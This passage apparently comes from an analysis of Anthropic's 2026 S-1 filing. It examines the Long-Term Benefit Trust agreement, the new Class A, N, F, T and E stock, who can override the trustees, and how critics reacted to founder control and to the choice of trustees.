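Rijo counted 33 exhibits and listed the trust agreement as Exhibit 99.1, next to a founder agreement numbered 99.2. Companies can black out parts of some exhibits if the information is private or confidential and also not material, which roughly means it would not matter to a reasonable investor. Rijo's overview mentions redactions only in the commercial agreements, where Anthropic withheld details such as chip prices and the revenue targets that unlock some of Google's funding. Anthropic would have struggled to justify redacting the stockholder override, because investors would care who can take away the trustees' powers.

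Rijo does not say in the overview whether Exhibit 99.1 is the 2023 version of the agreement or one that Anthropic rewrote for the offering. If Anthropic rewrote it, investors can learn from the exhibit how the Trust works now, but not how easily stockholders could have overridden the trustees over the previous three years.

Other exhibits bear on questions loops had raised before the filing. They include a stockholders' agreement, five charter and bylaw documents, and an investors' rights agreement, the kind of contract in which loops expected to find extra powers for the director elected by preferred stockholders.

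Rijo's overview lists nothing called a Voting Agreement. Private companies' voting agreements commonly end when the company goes public, so Anthropic's may have expired, or the stockholders' agreement may have taken over part of its role. Either way, the Voting Agreement could have shaped the Trust's earlier choices of directors if the Trust had signed it.

### The new classes of stock

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. The table combines the description on the S-1's cover with details from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

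| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
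| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |

The Trust holds the single share of Class T stock. It has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, so its formal power still comes from choosing directors. The founders' company elects the remaining directors with its single share of Class F stock. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the Trust and the founders' company can together elect the whole board. Ordinary buyers of Class A stock normally elect no directors.

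Press reports disagreed about what else the Trust can do. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) called the Trust opaque and said it could stop company decisions. But according to Popular AI, the S-1 explicitly states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both could be right if the Trust can veto a few exceptional decisions, although in 2023 Anthropic and its lawyers described only a right to advance notice. Bilanz may instead have meant that the Trust can stop decisions indirectly, through the directors it elects.

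Class F stock gives the founders far more votes than their investment would. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of all Anthropic stock. Those figures imply that the founders together own roughly 10% of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but neither these gifts nor issuing more stock to the public will reduce the Class F vote.

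The exhibits also show that a donor can give shares to charity and keep the votes. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies, contracts that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities.

The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, noted that any four of the seven can therefore control it. The number needed for a majority falls as founders leave. The share lasts until the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, so two of the three remaining founders could eventually control a majority of the general vote.

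If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if only six founders remain and they split three to three, while 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, then 60% of the Class F votes also count in favour, and the proposal gets 60% of the total. In effect, the holders of Class A stock, who include the founders, decide the outcome.

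### Who can overrule the trustees now

In June 2026, people still understood the override as a power held by investors. Fortune (2026) described a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's, but noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust.

The new stock makes an override hard for outside investors to achieve alone. They can never hold more than 49.9% of the general vote, so any override that requires at least a majority of that vote also needs the founders' Class F votes. Amazon and Google, which Stein-Perlman had suspected could reach a supermajority, mainly hold non-voting Class N stock. That stock becomes Class A only when they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer.

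With 50.1% of the vote, the founders can win a simple majority vote but not a supermajority vote. Anthropic's 2024 certificate set a threshold of 85% for some changes to the Trust's rights. If overriding the Trust took that share of the general vote, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Holders of just over 30% of the Class A votes could stop them.

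Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, read the S-1 closely and described a different arrangement, in which the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). On this reading, outside investors could neither force nor prevent an override.

Other reports about Class E stock are consistent with this. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the employees' stock would provide tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI says that it votes on "specified protections". Obvious candidates would be protections for the Trust's powers and tie-breaking votes in disputes between the founders and the trustees.

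But the same descriptions would fit a rule that only lets employees veto changes to the Trust. In that case, the founders might still need the support of other stockholders, and the employees would be an additional safeguard for the trustees. Mowshowitz's list of main findings omits the percentages and whether the employees vote as a separate class. His reading is plausible, and he worked through the whole document, but whether it is right depends heavily on the exact votes required.

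If he is right, the override has changed since 2023, because Class E stock did not exist before the offering and the original rules cannot have given its holders a role. Either Anthropic rewrote the Trust Agreement, or it put the employees' power in the new certificate of incorporation. Loops had predicted a further amendment to the certificate just before the listing, and expected it to be much more interesting than September's.

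The change would protect the trustees from the investors Stein-Perlman worried about, those who would sacrifice safety for profit, because such investors could no longer act against the trustees on their own. But it would leave the trustees exposed to Anthropic's management, which they may also need to act against. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who lead Anthropic, both belong to the founders' company. If the Trust's directors tried to dismiss either of them, an appeal to the founders and employees would go to the Amodeis' closest colleagues.

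OpenAI's staff had no formal vote when the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but their pressure helped bring him back. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's staff could vote to defeat the trustees in a similar dispute. They would have reason to think about their jobs when voting, although they might care more about Anthropic's mission than outside investors do. According to Rijo, employees who leave to work for a rival lose their Class E stock, which keeps competitors' staff from voting but also excludes some people who may have left because they disagreed with management.

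Mowshowitz went further and predicted that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through the Class F share. The share alone would not give them that control, since it elects only a minority of the directors and the board can replace the chief executive. His prediction holds only if the founders can overrule the Trust or the trustees choose not to oppose them. He also expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave. This fits the expiry rules, because the Class F share can lapse while the Class T share has no end date.

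### The demands one by one

| Demand | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Publish the full Trust Agreement | Met for the version filed, provided that the exhibit is complete |
| Disclose the votes needed for an override | Partly met: the filing covers the new structure, but the earlier percentages may still be private |
| Explain who can enforce the Trust | Probably met through the agreement itself |
| Commit to announcing changes | Partly met through securities law |
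| Say what is happening with the Trust | Mostly met |

The first two demands overlap, because loops had inferred that the override was in the Trust Agreement. If so, a complete exhibit has to include the votes required for an override, which would show how secure the trustees are today. The exhibit might not answer Stein-Perlman's original question, about a supermajority that Anthropic had advertised since 2023 and described as rising over time. Only the earlier agreement could show what that percentage was and whether it rose.

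**Enforcement.** Unless Anthropic has removed the clause, a complete agreement should give the share of equity that stockholders need to enforce the Trust and how long they must have held it. Those numbers matter more now that anyone can buy stock. Judging by the size of the Public Benefit Fund, 1% of Anthropic was worth roughly $14 billion at the offering price, so even a low percentage would limit enforcement to the founders and very large investors, unless smaller stockholders could combine their holdings.

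**Notice of changes.** Listed companies in the US generally have to report an amendment to their certificate of incorporation on a public Form 8-K within four business days, unless they have already disclosed it in a proxy statement. The same deadline applies when a director resigns or a new one joins outside a stockholders' meeting. For a new director, the company must also describe any arrangement with other people that led to the selection. This should prevent a repeat of the silence about who appointed Chris Liddell.

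The rules are less clear about the Trust Agreement. Companies also use the 8-K to report amendments to material contracts made outside the ordinary course of business. But Anthropic filed the agreement under number 99, the SEC's category for additional exhibits, rather than with the fourteen contracts it listed as material, so it might argue that an amendment needs no prompt report unless it also affects stockholders' rights. The rules also don't specifically cover the arrival or departure of a trustee. Stein-Perlman had asked for a commitment covering the Trust directly, and an explicit promise from Anthropic would still add something beyond its legal duties.

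Anthropic amended the S-1 several times before selling shares, and each amendment was public, so readers could follow the changes. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Trust's powers in the same words as the October version. It differs slightly on Class E stock, which Anthropic now planned to authorise immediately before completing the offering instead of on completion.

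**The current state of the Trust.** In 2024 Stein-Perlman did not know who sat on the board or whether the trustees had elected anyone. By October 2026 the names of the trustees and directors were public.

It was less clear whether the Trust was using its full power. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, reviewed the public record before the offering and answered "Kinda" to whether the Trust elects a majority of directors. Anthropic had announced in April 2026 that Vas Narasimhan's appointment gave the Trust's directors a majority, but Kreps's resignation the next month ended that majority. Anthropic worded the S-1's cover carefully, stating that the Trust's directors will make up a majority of the "authorized" members, a count that includes empty seats.

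### How critics reacted

Much of the criticism after the filing was about the founders. Wise thought seven people were a worryingly small group to control the general vote, and four an even smaller one. Anthropic justified the choice by calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Wise replied that public stockholders would have to take this on faith because they could not outvote the founders. He also noted that the group leaves out Benjamin Mann, who the prospectus acknowledges is often called a co-founder.

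Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Large investors have opposed such arrangements for years. Anthropic's is more unusual because the founders have 50.1% of the general vote but cannot use it to elect a majority of the board. This limit and the possibility of an override both affect who controls the company, so neither the founders' vote share nor the number of Trust seats is enough to judge control.

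Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) objected to the trustees themselves. The socialist magazine noted that one of the four people who elect most of Anthropic's board runs a leading national security think tank, a reference to Fontaine. It argued that the security establishment had gained influence over Anthropic without having to buy it. This complaint differs from Stein-Perlman's, and even ideal terms in the trust agreement would not resolve it, because the trustees choose their own successors.

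Mowshowitz also had doubts about the membership, and thought the Trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". According to the S-1, the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine's work clearly covers national security, Bernanke's public policy, and Shah has run large charities. Stubbs is a physicist who also advises the US government on national security. Unlike Paul Christiano in 2023, none of them came to the Trust from an organisation devoted mainly to AI safety. They may still judge the risks well, but they will probably depend more on Anthropic's own staff or outside advisers to explain them.
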